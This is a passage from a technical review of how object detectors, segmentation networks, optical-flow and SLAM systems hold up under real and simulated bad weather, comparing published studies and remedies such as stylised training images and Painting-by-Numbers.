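Darkness was the worst condition for all three detectors, and it hurt Co-DETR most. Co-DETR scores higher than SAM 3 on ordinary COCO images (65.9 versus 56.4), but SAM 3 led by 14 points on unlit roads. Gohari and colleagues suggest that the text prompt helps SAM 3 when little is visible, but they did not test this, and SAM 3's much larger training set could also explain the lead.

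The size of the loss is harder to establish. Only the campus route has a reference recording in good light, and SAM 3 scored 49.6 on that recording but 68.9 on the same route in fog. Co-DETR also did better in the fog, by 8 points. Since fog doesn't improve a camera image, the frames must have differed in some other way, such as how many objects were far away or partly hidden. Each average for one route and condition also rests on only roughly 130 objects, about four per frame, spread over eight classes.

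The route affected scores more than most of the weather conditions did. Averaged over the six conditions, every detector scored between 15 and 19 points higher on the rural route than on the highway. Apart from darkness, each detector's scores differed by no more than 7 points across the conditions in the table. A study that recorded fog on a rural route and rain on a highway would probably conclude that rain is much worse than fog, because of the difference in route.

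YOLOv8's low scores may also be partly due to the scoring method. Gohari and colleagues discarded every box with a confidence below 0.5 before computing AP, which lowers the score of a detector that finds objects but assigns them low confidence. This is a reasonable way to test a system that will use the same cut-off, but it makes the scores hard to compare with ordinary COCO results.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of street scenes recorded in fog, rain and snow and at night. They measured AP50, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

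| Detector | Clear score | Loss in fog | Loss in snow | Loss in rain | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0% | 23% | 25% | 53% |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 24% | 29% | 58% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 16% | 19% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 24% | 35% | 63% |

Night again caused the largest losses. The percentages also reflect a change of dataset, because the clear images come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC. The study counts any improvement as a 0% loss, as with YOLO11m, which scored slightly higher in fog than on clear days.

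Rare classes account for much of the loss. The average gives the four classes equal weight, but the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91% at night, while its score for cars fell by 22%. Faster R-CNN's score fell by 50% at night over the four classes but by 25% for cars alone, which is close to the 28% that Michaelis and colleagues found within BDD100K.

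The fog results seem to contradict Foggy Cityscapes, where Faster R-CNN lost 17% of its AP even in the lightest fog. The recorded fog may have been thinner, or its labels may omit cars that the fog hid. AP50 is also more lenient than the COCO score that Michaelis and colleagues used, so boxes that fog made slightly less precise would still count as correct. The fog images also contain only 23 buses, which adds some uncertainty. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by simulating the density of a recorded fog on clear images of the same streets.

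The two studies' results for transformers also appear to conflict. Co-DETR and SAM 3 use attention and clearly beat YOLOv8, while DETR, an older attention-based detector, came last in the test by Mahin and colleagues. DETR scored only 28.0 even in clear weather, less than half of YOLO11m's score. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors at the same learning rate, which is much higher than usual for DETR, so its poor result may be due more to the training than to the design.

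At night, the detectors' errors were mostly missed people rather than false detections. YOLO11m's precision for people was 75% by day and 74% at night, but its recall fell from 55% to 36%. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct. For YOLO11m, it was 0.021 by day and 0.014 at night, so the confidences became slightly more accurate even as the detector missed more people. Calibration error doesn't account for missed people because it covers only the boxes that a detector returns.

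### Ranking segmentation models by artificial corruptions

Recorded conditions don't isolate the effect of weather well, but they can still show whether models that do better on artificial corruptions also do better under real conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this for segmentation in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They measured the mIoU of models trained on Cityscapes, both on Cityscapes images with the 15 usual corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across the models.

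The last column of the table converts each correlation $r$ into the share of model pairs that both tests would put in the same order. The percentages are rough because the formula, $\frac{1}{2}+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, holds if the scores follow a bell curve. Random guessing would put 50% of pairs in the same order.

| Artificial corruption | Recorded condition | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
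| Mean of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.76 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 59% |

Artificial snow works well for choosing a model, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks quite different from real snow. Artificial fog is only slightly better than guessing, which may be because it ignores distance or because severity 3 is too mild to separate good models from bad ones. Frost matched recorded fog better than the fog corruption did, perhaps because a half-transparent layer of ice hides the scene in a similar way. But with several possible pairings, one good match can arise by luck.

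The ImageNet-C brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it was unlikely to be a good substitute for night. Darkening images would be closer, but it would still leave out headlights, street lamps and low-light sensor noise.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the losses are similar. Suppose three models all have a clean mIoU of 80.

| Model | Artificial snow | Loss | Recorded snow | Loss |
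|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 74 | 6 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 71 | 9 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 68 | 12 |

The correlation between the two snow scores is exactly 1, because the recorded score is always 56 plus 0.3 times the artificial one. Artificial snow ranks the models correctly but overstates every loss by more than a factor of three. If the recorded scores were 30, 20 and 10, the correlation would still be 1, but the artificial test would understate the losses. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, regardless of the line's position or steepness. To predict the loss in real snow, a developer would need at least a few recorded results to estimate the line, which could change with a new camera or city.

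The correlations may also be weaker evidence about robustness than they seem. A model that is better at segmentation in general will tend to score higher on clean images, corrupted images and ACDC, and this alone would produce a positive correlation. Comparing the share of clean performance that each model keeps in the two tests would remove much of this effect. The effect matters little to someone choosing a model, who only needs the ranking to be right, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a defence against artificial snow also works in real snow.

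Agnihotri and colleagues describe artificial corruptions as a reliable proxy "for relative analysis". This description fits the results for the average and for snow, but not for fog or night. They also found that a model's worst score over the 15 corruptions correlated slightly better with its performance on ACDC than its mean score did.

### Camera tracking and optical flow

For SLAM, Thomas and colleagues compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM on three 4Seasons drives, each matched to a compound corruption of the KITTI route. Each entry gives the system with the lower absolute pose error and the difference in metres. The results for the artificial corruptions are averages over five severities.

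| Artificial condition | Better system | Recorded condition | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 |
| Fog with contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 |
| Brightness with contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 | Cloudy evening | DPVO, by 10.9 |

Two matches out of three are weak evidence, since random guessing would do at least as well half the time. The similar margins in rain are probably a coincidence, because the routes, cameras and motion differ. Even on clean KITTI drives, which of the two systems did better depended on the route. Each 4Seasons condition has only one drive and one run, so the evening result may reflect the road more than the light. A winter morning is also only a loose match for fog.

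Thomas and colleagues attribute the reversal to effects the corruption leaves out, including automatic exposure, headlights, uneven lighting and blur from movement in poor light. This is plausible, but a more elaborate simulation did not help. On KITTI, only the cruder, separate brightness and contrast corruptions happened to favour DPVO, as the real evening drive did.

Agreement between two simulations also doesn't show that either is realistic. For DPVO, the five severities had exactly the same order of difficulty under the low-light and brightness-with-contrast corruptions, but results from either corruption would have led to choosing the wrong system for the evening drive.

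For optical flow, Oei and colleagues checked RobustSpring's noise results against real footage. They used a noise estimator to find the noisiest 10% of KITTI frames. These frames have no clean versions, so the stability score from RobustSpring was not available. Instead, they compared each model's error on the noisy frames with its error on the others:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{EPE_{\text{noisy}}-EPE_{\text{other}}}{EPE_{\text{clean}}}$$

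Dividing by the clean error adjusts for some models doing better on KITTI in general. Models that were relatively stable under artificial noise also tended to lose less accuracy on the noisy frames. The exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected from its RobustSpring results, possibly because it had trained on KITTI and memorized some of it.

The noisy and less noisy frames show different scenes, so noise may not be the only cause of the difference. Estimators can also mistake fine texture, such as leaves or gravel, for noise. Still, the result supports using artificial noise to choose a flow model for a noisy camera. It doesn't cover rain and snow, which dominate RobustSpring's average score.

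### The same scene in clear and bad weather

Some of these problems disappear if a camera records the same scene in clear and bad weather. WeatherProof is a segmentation dataset built from paired images of this kind. It has more than 174,000 images, according to *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (Chai, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Each pair shows nearly the same layout, once in clear weather and once in rain, fog or snow, so one set of labels fits both images.

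On the campus route, SAM 3 scored 19 points higher in fog than in good light. Differences between the scenes could not have caused this gap if both recordings had shown the same cars in the same places. With such pairs, a researcher can subtract the two scores for each scene and average the differences, so that easy and hard scenes no longer distort the result.

Chai and colleagues used the pairs for a competition entry and did not measure this difference. Their model scored an mIoU of 0.69 after training on clear images alone, and a higher mIoU after they added the degraded images to its training. Without its score on the clear images, we can't tell how much the weather lowered its accuracy. The figures also need checking, because Chai and colleagues report identical mIoU and Dice scores in every test, but Dice is always higher than IoU unless the overlap is zero or perfect. An IoU of 0.69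 for a single class corresponds to a Dice score of about 0.82.

Paired images are also limited to scenes that hardly change between the two photographs. WeatherProof's ten classes include trees, roads, buildings, sky and several kinds of ground, but no cars or people. The dataset can therefore be used to test whether fog makes a model confuse a road with the verge, but not whether fog makes it miss a cyclist.

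### Which corruptions stand in for which conditions

How far artificial corruptions can replace recordings of bad weather depends on the weather condition and on the decision the test is meant to inform. The evidence that they can replace recordings for ranking models is uneven.

| Recorded condition | Closest artificial test | Evidence | Use for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | ImageNet-C snow | Correlation of 0.87 across segmentation models | Good for segmentation |
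| Mixed bad weather | Mean of the 15 corruptions | Correlation of 0.76 across segmentation models | Fair, for a first shortlist |
| Sensor noise | Gaussian and similar noise | Similar order of flow models on noisy KITTI frames | Fair for optical flow |
| Fog | Frost, or fog that uses depth | Correlation of 0.68 for frost; no ranking test for depth-based fog | Uncertain |
| Rain | Simulated rain with reduced contrast | Same better tracker on one recorded drive | Weak |
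| Night | None | Correlation of 0.27 for brightness; wrong tracker in the evening | None |

Salient-object models ranked similarly in simulated and real weather, which also supports using simulation to choose models. But those tests mixed several kinds of weather, so they don't show whether simulated fog or darkness alone would have given similar rankings.

Artificial corruptions are more useful for finding the cause of a failure. A developer who suspects that a detector misses distant pedestrians in fog can raise $\beta$ step by step on the same street and see at what distance the detector starts to miss them. Recordings don't allow this, and the test is informative even if the fog is not perfectly realistic.

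None of the artificial tests has been shown to predict how much performance a system will lose in real weather. To estimate that loss, a developer needs bad-weather recordings made with the system's cameras on the roads where it will run, and a clear-weather drive along the same route for comparison. Thomas and colleagues recommend running the tests in order of cost, from simple corruptions to geometry-aware ones to recorded conditions.

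Night recordings should come first if the budget is limited. Night lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by 28% on BDD100K, halved the scores of all five detectors on ACDC, and gave each detector its lowest average on the four routes. The standard 15 corruptions also represent night worse than any other condition.

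## Does robustness carry over from classification?

Testing a detector on recorded weather takes much more work than testing a classifier on ImageNet-C, so developers could save a lot of effort if results from classification carried over to other tasks. This could happen in two ways. A backbone that is robust to corruption as a classifier might stay robust inside a detector. General conclusions about classifiers, such as that larger ones are more robust, might also hold for detectors, segmentation networks or flow models, whatever their initial weights.

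### Four backbones in two new tasks

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, ran the main controlled experiment on backbones. They compared four of similar size, all trained to classify ImageNet:

- a plain ResNet-50
- a ResNet-50 trained with ANT, which adds noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible
- a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through a randomly altered image-processing network, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture
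- Swin-T, the smallest Swin transformer, with no special training for robustness

They attached each backbone to Mask R-CNN for detection on COCO and to the UperNet head for segmentation on ADE20K. At first they froze the backbone and trained only the head, on clean images. The table gives the relative loss under corruption, $1-rPC$, in per cent. The last column is the average of the four groups, weighted by the number of corruptions in each.

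| Task | Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Plain ResNet-50 | 36 | 44 | 21 | 18 | 29 |
| COCO | ResNet-50, ANT | 22 | 39 | 18 | 16 | 24 |
| COCO | ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 16 | 29 | 15 | 11 | 18 |
| COCO | Swin-T | 18 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| ADE20K | Plain ResNet-50 | 49 | 29 | 17 | 26 | 29 |
| ADE20K | ResNet-50, ANT | 18 | 23 | 13 | 26 | 20 |
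| ADE20K | ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 20 | 19 | 13 | 19 | 18 |
| ADE20K | Swin-T | 14 | 24 | 16 | 14 | 17 |

With a frozen backbone, robustness clearly carried over. DeepAugment and AugMix cut the loss under noise by more than half in both tasks, although neither task's head was trained on corrupted images. The pattern of gains across corruption types also carried over. ANT, which trains a network on noise, cut the loss under noise on ADE20K from 49% to 18% but made no difference in simulated weather.

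These losses are smaller than the 50% that Mask R-CNN lost on COCO-C in tests by Michaelis and colleagues. Yamada and Otani's formula averages over corruptions but not over severities, so they may have used a single, milder severity.

Yamada and Otani then retrained each entire network, which is more common because it usually gives better clean scores. Swin-T now had the smallest relative loss in both tasks, although the ResNet with DeepAugment and AugMix had been the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C. Both specially trained ResNets kept some of their advantage over the plain one, which lost more.

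### How retraining can erase robustness

Training on a new task's clean images does nothing to preserve robustness. Suppose a network estimates the position of an object's edge from two features. The fine feature has a mean squared error of 1 on clean images and 16 on noisy ones. The coarse feature has an error of 4 on both. If the network gives weight $w$ to the fine feature and $1-w$ to the coarse one, and their errors are independent, its own error is

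$$4(1-w)^2 + e\,w^2$$

where $e$ is 1 on clean images and 16 on noisy ones.

| Stage | $w$ | Clean error | Error under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining on noisy images | 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Partly retrained on clean images | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Fully retrained on clean images | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.4 |

Each weight in the first and last rows is the best for the images used at that stage. Retraining cuts the clean error by two thirds but more than triples the error under noise, which a developer who looked only at clean scores would miss.

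If this is what happens in real networks, retraining that changes the weights less should preserve more robustness. Yamada and Otani tested this with backbones trained on ImageNet using PRIME, another augmentation method. They retrained the backbones at different learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. Lower learning rates reduced the relative loss, but they also reduced the clean score and, on COCO, the score on corrupted images. All versions had the same computing budget, so those with lower learning rates may not have finished learning the task.

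Another option is to apply PRIME again during retraining. On ADE20K, this raised the mIoU under corruption from 28.6 to 30.6 and left the clean score almost unchanged. On COCO, it lowered the AP from 36.4 to 31.5 on clean images and from 28.3 to 24.8 on corrupted ones, although the share of AP lost to corruption fell slightly, from 22% to 21%. Yamada and Otani kept PRIME's ImageNet settings, and tuning them for detection might have helped.

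### What Swin-T's lead can show

Yamada and Otani attribute Swin-T's lead to its architecture. They argue that augmentation stores robustness in the weights, which retraining changes, while robustness that comes from how the layers are connected should survive. The change between the two experiments fits this explanation. With frozen backbones, the ResNet trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did better than Swin-T on COCO and about equally well on ADE20K, but it fell behind on both datasets after retraining.

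Yamada and Otani acknowledge that their experiment compares only two architectures. The architectures also differed in their training. For Swin-T, they used the settings from the original Swin work. For the ResNets, they used the defaults of two common software packages but tuned the learning rate for detection. Swin's usual ImageNet training also includes strong augmentation, though it wasn't designed for corruption robustness.

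Training differences of this kind can have a large effect. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists an mCE on ImageNet-C of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 72.8 for one trained with AugMix alone, and 66.5 for one trained with a modern recipe. Part of the apparent effect of Swin's architecture may therefore come from its training. Comparing Swin-T with a modern convolutional network of the same size, trained in the same way at both stages, would help separate the effects of architecture and training.

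### Smaller pictures and adversarial training

Robustness did not carry over when Yamada and Otani retrained the backbones on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The plain ResNet-50 had the smallest relative loss, smaller than that of Swin-T and both specially trained ResNets.

This is surprising, because CIFAR-10 is a classification task like ImageNet, while detection and segmentation need new kinds of output. Having similar images may matter more than having the same kind of output. COCO and ADE20K contain ordinary photographs much like those in ImageNet, whereas CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Yamada and Otani did not test this explanation, but the result is a reason not to assume that a robust backbone will help with, say, thermal or medical images.

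Adversarially trained backbones showed another mismatch between classification and detection or segmentation. Yamada and Otani retrained four ResNet-50s that had been adversarially trained with perturbation limits of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. The one with the smallest limit did best on ImageNet-C but had the largest relative loss in detection and segmentation.

Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training does not help robustness carry over. But networks trained with larger perturbation limits lost a smaller share of their performance in the new tasks, though their clean scores were also lower. The result is therefore stronger evidence that ImageNet-C can rank backbones wrongly than that adversarial training has no effect. Across many models in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, robustness to adversarial attacks was only loosely related to robustness to corruptions in segmentation. The two showed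 no relation in detection, but worst-case scores there were too low to be very informative.

### Pretraining on stylised pictures

Michaelis and colleagues tested a different kind of robust backbone, pretrained on Stylised ImageNet. This dataset replaces the textures of each photograph with those of a randomly chosen painting, so a network has to recognise a cat by its shape rather than its fur. The researchers pretrained the backbone of Faster R-CNN on ordinary ImageNet, the stylised version, or both, then trained the detector on ordinary photographs.

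| Pretraining | PASCAL VOC clean | PASCAL VOC mPC | PASCAL VOC rPC | COCO clean | COCO mPC | COCO rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 45.7 | 57.4% | 31.8 | 15.5 | 48.7% |
| Stylised | 75.1 | 48.2 | 63.6% | 29.8 | 15.3 | 51.3% |
| Both | 78.0 | 50.6 | 64.2% | 31.1 | 16.0 | 51.4% |
| Both, then ordinary again | 79.0 | 48.9 | 61.4% | 32.3 | 16.2 | 50.1% |

Pretraining on both sets raised mPC by 4.9 points on PASCAL VOC but by only 0.5 on COCO. COCO has far more training images, so training the detector probably changed the pretrained backbone more. The gain could also be smaller on COCO because its stricter score gives less credit for objects found with imprecise boxes.

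The last row shows that some robustness can disappear before detection training begins. On PASCAL VOC, a final round of training on ordinary ImageNet raised the clean score by one point but removed about a third of the gain in mPC. On COCO, the same round slightly improved both scores. Michaelis and colleagues found that stylising the detector's own training images worked better than stylising only the pretraining images.

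### One training method in three tasks

A training method might work in several tasks even if the weights it produces become less robust when retrained. Yang and colleagues developed a method by studying classifiers, then also tested it on detection and segmentation. Early in training, the method compares how the filters in the backbone's first stage respond to clean and corrupted images. It keeps the half whose responses change least and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of the filters it kept. Training then continues as usual.

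Their reason for choosing the first stage is also relevant to how robustness passes from backbone to head. In a ResNet-18, they measured how much each feature changed relative to the change in the image. They found many stable features in the early layers but few in the later ones. When they kept only the more stable half of the first-stage features, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy narrowed throughout the rest of the network. This supports the argument that later layers depend heavily on the information early layers preserve.

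The method raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%. In segmentation, DeepLabv3+ improved by a similar amount on corrupted Cityscapes images, from 36.2 to 39.2. Detectors gained less on COCO-C, where Faster R-CNN improved from 17.5 to 18.2 and four other detectors built on a ResNet-50 improved by 0.5 or 0.6. Two YOLO detectors gained 1.5 and 2.2 points but lost about one point on clean images.

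Even the gains in segmentation largely disappeared in real weather. Across six segmentation networks, the average gain was 4.1 points on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images but only 0.9 on ACDC's real-weather images, and most of that 0.9 came from GCNet. Mask2Former gained the most on the corrupted images (6.3 points) but lost 0.2 points on ACDC.

### Frozen backbones trained without labels

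Yamada and Otani froze ResNets to keep their robustness, but noted that freezing lowers performance on clean images. Newer backbones may avoid that loss. The DINO family consists mostly of vision transformers trained on unlabelled images to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same image. Developers often use them frozen, with a new head for each task.

*DINOv3* (2025) compares several large frozen backbones by training a simple linear classifier on each.

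| Backbone | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| PE Core | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 31.2 |

DINOv3 had the lowest error under corruption. Its detector combined the same frozen backbone with a trained head of 100 million parameters and reached 65.6 AP on clean COCO images, slightly above leading systems with retrained backbones. On ADE20K, a segmentation network with a frozen DINOv3 backbone also matched the best published result. Freezing these backbones no longer seems to greatly reduce performance on clean images.

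The evidence that robustness carries over is less direct. The DINOv3 detector scored 66.4 on COCO-O, and its closest competitors scored 63.6 to 64.0. COCO-O shows COCO's object classes in sketches, cartoons, bad weather and other unusual conditions. Its "effective robustness" score subtracts 0.45 times the clean AP to adjust for how well each detector does on ordinary images, and DINOv3 still led by about two points. But COCO-O uses different pictures rather than corrupted copies of COCO's, and it mixes changes of style with weather. The DINOv3 backbone also has seven billion parameters, several times as many as its competitors, so its size could explain the lead.

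Several smaller studies suggest that DINOv2's features are stable under corruption. *Align & Invert* (2025) blurred or shrank 100 ImageNet pictures and found that each patch's features stayed close to the original's, even when the pictures looked badly degraded. But stable features don't guarantee correct boxes or labels. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested task performance and reported that DINOv2 held up well under blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, although an ordinary adversarial attack ruined its results.

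Relative and absolute scores can rank models differently here too. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested models that match the same part on two different objects, such as the left ears of two cats. Under difficult conditions, DINOv2 kept 92% of its clean performance, while Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator whose internal features also work for matching, kept 88%. Stable Diffusion still had the higher average score under those conditions, and combining the two raised the score further, from 60.8% to 62.0%.

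None of these comparisons shows what happens when the same DINO backbone is first frozen and then fully retrained. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) comes closest, in a task that requires finding the manipulated parts of a photograph. It compares full retraining with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ in place and learns a small correction,

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers and $r = 32$, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers where full retraining would change more than a million.

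LoRA did better than full retraining at every backbone size, and a large DINOv3 backbone with LoRA was consistently the best under image perturbations. The paper attributes LoRA's advantage to the general features it preserves, which agrees with Yamada and Otani's account of erasure. But detecting image manipulation depends on faint traces that matter little for recognizing objects, so the same comparison on COCO-C would be more informative for ordinary detectors.

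### Conclusions about classifiers in other tasks

Which general conclusions about classifiers carry over depends on the task. The table compares four of these conclusions with the evidence on detection, segmentation, optical flow and camera tracking. It leaves out saliency models because there are too few tests of them.

| Conclusion from classification | Detection | Segmentation | Optical flow | Odometry and SLAM |
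|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better clean scores bring better scores under corruption | Yes | Mostly | Weakly, and often not under noise | Not among six systems |
| Transformers beat convolutional networks | Yes, with an exception | Yes | No controlled test | No comparable test |
| Larger models are more robust | Moderately | Weakly | No controlled test | No comparable test |
| Noise is among the most harmful corruptions | Yes, with blur | Yes, with snow | Weather is worse | Yes, with weather |

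**Clean performance.** In detection, as in classification, a stronger backbone raises scores on corrupted images but barely changes the number of points lost to corruption. For segmentation, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* describes the relationship between clean performance and robustness as strong in its summary, but only as "some correlation" in its discussion of ADE20K. Kamann and Rother's evidence that better segmentation models also lose fewer points came mainly from one architecture.

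Yang and colleagues' segmentation baselines all use a ResNet-50 backbone, so they also allow a comparison of heads. On ADE20K, Mask2Former scored 5.1 points higher than DeepLabv3+ on clean images and 3.9 points higher on corrupted ones. On Cityscapes, it led by only 0.7 points on clean images but by 4.6 on corrupted ones. A better head can therefore help more under corruption in segmentation than it did in detection, though differences in training may also have contributed.

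Clean accuracy also does not reliably predict robustness among the newest classifiers. SigLIP 2 was more accurate than DINOv3 on clean ImageNet images, but its error on ImageNet-C was about 50% higher. Clean scores in this generation are too close together for developers to choose a backbone from them alone, so they also need to test on corrupted images.

**Transformers.** The advantage of transformer backbones is the most consistent result across classification, detection and segmentation. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found it in both segmentation and detection, and Swin-T led after retraining in Yamada and Otani's experiment. ConvNeXt-B, the exception among convolutional backbones in detection, borrows much of its design and training from transformers. The advantage may therefore come more from modern backbone design and training than from attention. These results support choosing a transformer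 among existing models more than they support attention as the cause of the robustness.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that model size affects robustness less than work on classifiers had suggested. But it did not test classifiers itself, and the work it cites for the expected effect is a study of what networks lose when weights are removed after training, which is different from training a smaller network.

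Yamada and Otani compared sizes within one family, which removes much of the variation in design. Larger Swin backbones generally had smaller relative losses in both tasks. The exception was Swin-B (88 million parameters), which lost more than Swin-S (50 million) when both were pretrained on the standard ImageNet set. After pretraining on a much larger version of ImageNet, Swin-B lost less than Swin-S, so size seems to help when there is enough pretraining data.

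Comparing different model families can hide this effect. Even among classifiers, EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, had a much higher error on ImageNet-C than DINOv2, with about one billion. The weak correlations in detection and segmentation may therefore reflect the mix of designs in the benchmark rather than a real difference between these tasks and classification.

Michaelis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which classifiers were especially vulnerable to blur and Gaussian noise. Both also do a lot of damage in other tasks, but which of the two is worse varies. With the same frozen ResNet-50, blur caused the largest relative loss in detection on COCO (44%), while noise caused the largest in segmentation on ADE20K (49%). Blur may do more damage in detection because it makes it harder to draw the precise boxes that COCO's strict score requires. The two tests also used different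 datasets and heads, so the task may not be the only cause.

The ranking of corruptions by harm also depends on the backbone. On ADE20K, noise was the most harmful group for the plain ResNet-50, weather for the ResNet-50 trained with ANT, and blur for Swin-T. A ranking from one model is therefore a poor guide to which corruptions to address in another, even on the same task.

### Missing tests for flow and odometry

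Nobody appears to have repeated Yamada and Otani's experiment for optical flow or visual odometry. Many flow networks, including RAFT, learn their features directly from pairs of frames with known motion instead of starting from an ImageNet classifier. DPVO and DROID-SLAM learn theirs in a similar way, and ORB-SLAM's features aren't learned. These systems therefore have no classifier weights through which robustness could carry over.

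The outputs of these tasks also make the general conclusions about robustness hard to test. Features that ignore fine texture may help a classifier but make it harder for a flow model to match points. Two camera-tracking systems with identical features can react differently to the same corruption because their other components differ. Comparing the parameter counts of DROID-SLAM and ORB-SLAM3 would be a poor way to measure the effect of size.

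Some newer systems would allow a better test. VGGT, a transformer that estimates camera poses and depth from a set of images, starts from a DINOv2 backbone. DINOv3 replaced this backbone with its own and retrained the system, which raised the pose score on two datasets of clean images, from 85.3 to 86.3 on one and from 88.2 to 89.6 on the other. Repeating the swap on corrupted images, with the backbone frozen in one version and retrained in another, would show whether robust features help locate a camera.

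## Trials of remedies

A robust backbone often loses part of its robustness when developers retrain it for detection or segmentation. Other remedies are to change the training images, label images taken in bad weather, adjust the network while it runs, or repair each image before detection. A fair trial of any of these needs a suitable control and a test on clean images. It also matters whether the network was trained on the corruptions used in the test.

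### Stylised training images

Style transfer, the technique behind Stylised ImageNet, gives photographs the textures of paintings so that a network trained on them relies more on shape. This may help with corrupted images because noise hides textures such as fur or brickwork and blur removes them, but the outline of a bus may survive both.

In a separate experiment from their pretraining on Stylised ImageNet, Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on its original training images, stylised versions of them, or both. They used none of the 15 test corruptions in training.

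| Training images | PASCAL VOC clean | PASCAL VOC mPC | COCO clean | COCO mPC | Cityscapes clean | Cityscapes mPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Training on both gave the highest mPC on every dataset. On Cityscapes, it raised mPC by 41% and lowered performance on clean images by only 0.1 points. On COCO, it raised performance by 2.2 points under corruption but lowered it by 1.7 on clean images. If AP averaged evenly over images, this trade would raise a camera's overall AP only when more than about 44% of its images were corrupted.

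On COCO, training on stylised images alone lowered both the clean and corrupted scores. It still raised rPC from 50% to 66%, because the clean score fell by a larger proportion.

The detector trained on both sets also did better in the simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes. In the densest fog, its AP was 26.2, compared with 18.7 after ordinary training. The gains were much smaller on the real images of BDD100K, where AP rose from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. The rain was mild, so there was little to gain there, but AP at night could have improved much more.

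The combined set also contains twice as many images as the ordinary one. If the detector made the same number of passes through each set, it took twice as many training steps on the combined set. A control trained for as many steps on ordinary images would show how much the extra steps mattered.

### Painting-by-Numbers

Style transfer may also help for a reason unrelated to shape. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, stylised Cityscapes images and found the results quite noisy, so a network trained on them might cope with noise simply because its training images contained it.

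Their alternative uses the segmentation labels. It fills every class in the label map with a random flat colour, then blends this painting $P$ with the original photograph $I$:

$$I_{\text{blend}} = \alpha P + (1-\alpha) I$$

At $\alpha = 0.8$, each pixel is 80% flat colour and 20% photograph. Half of the images in each training batch are blends, and the other half are unaltered. The value of $\alpha$ is drawn at random between a minimum of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the backbone, and a maximum of 0.99.

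Both the blending and the random colours matter. When Kamann and colleagues used pure paintings for half of each batch, the network segmented photographs and paintings well but became no more robust. They suspect it learned to treat the two as separate kinds of image. Painting each class in its average colour did not help either, because the colour then identified the class.

The control was the same DeepLabv3+ network, trained for the same number of steps on ordinary images. The table averages the published mIoU over five backbones. The noise scores leave out the strongest settings.

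| Test images | Ordinary training | Painting-by-Numbers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.3 | 76.3 | under 0.1 |
| Noise | 24.4 | 40.2 | +15.8 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 51.9 | 64.5 | +12.6 |
| Snow, spatter, fog, frost | 33.7 | 38.0 | +4.3 |
| Blur | 53.9 | 52.4 | −1.5 |
| JPEG | 30.2 | 20.5 | −9.7 |

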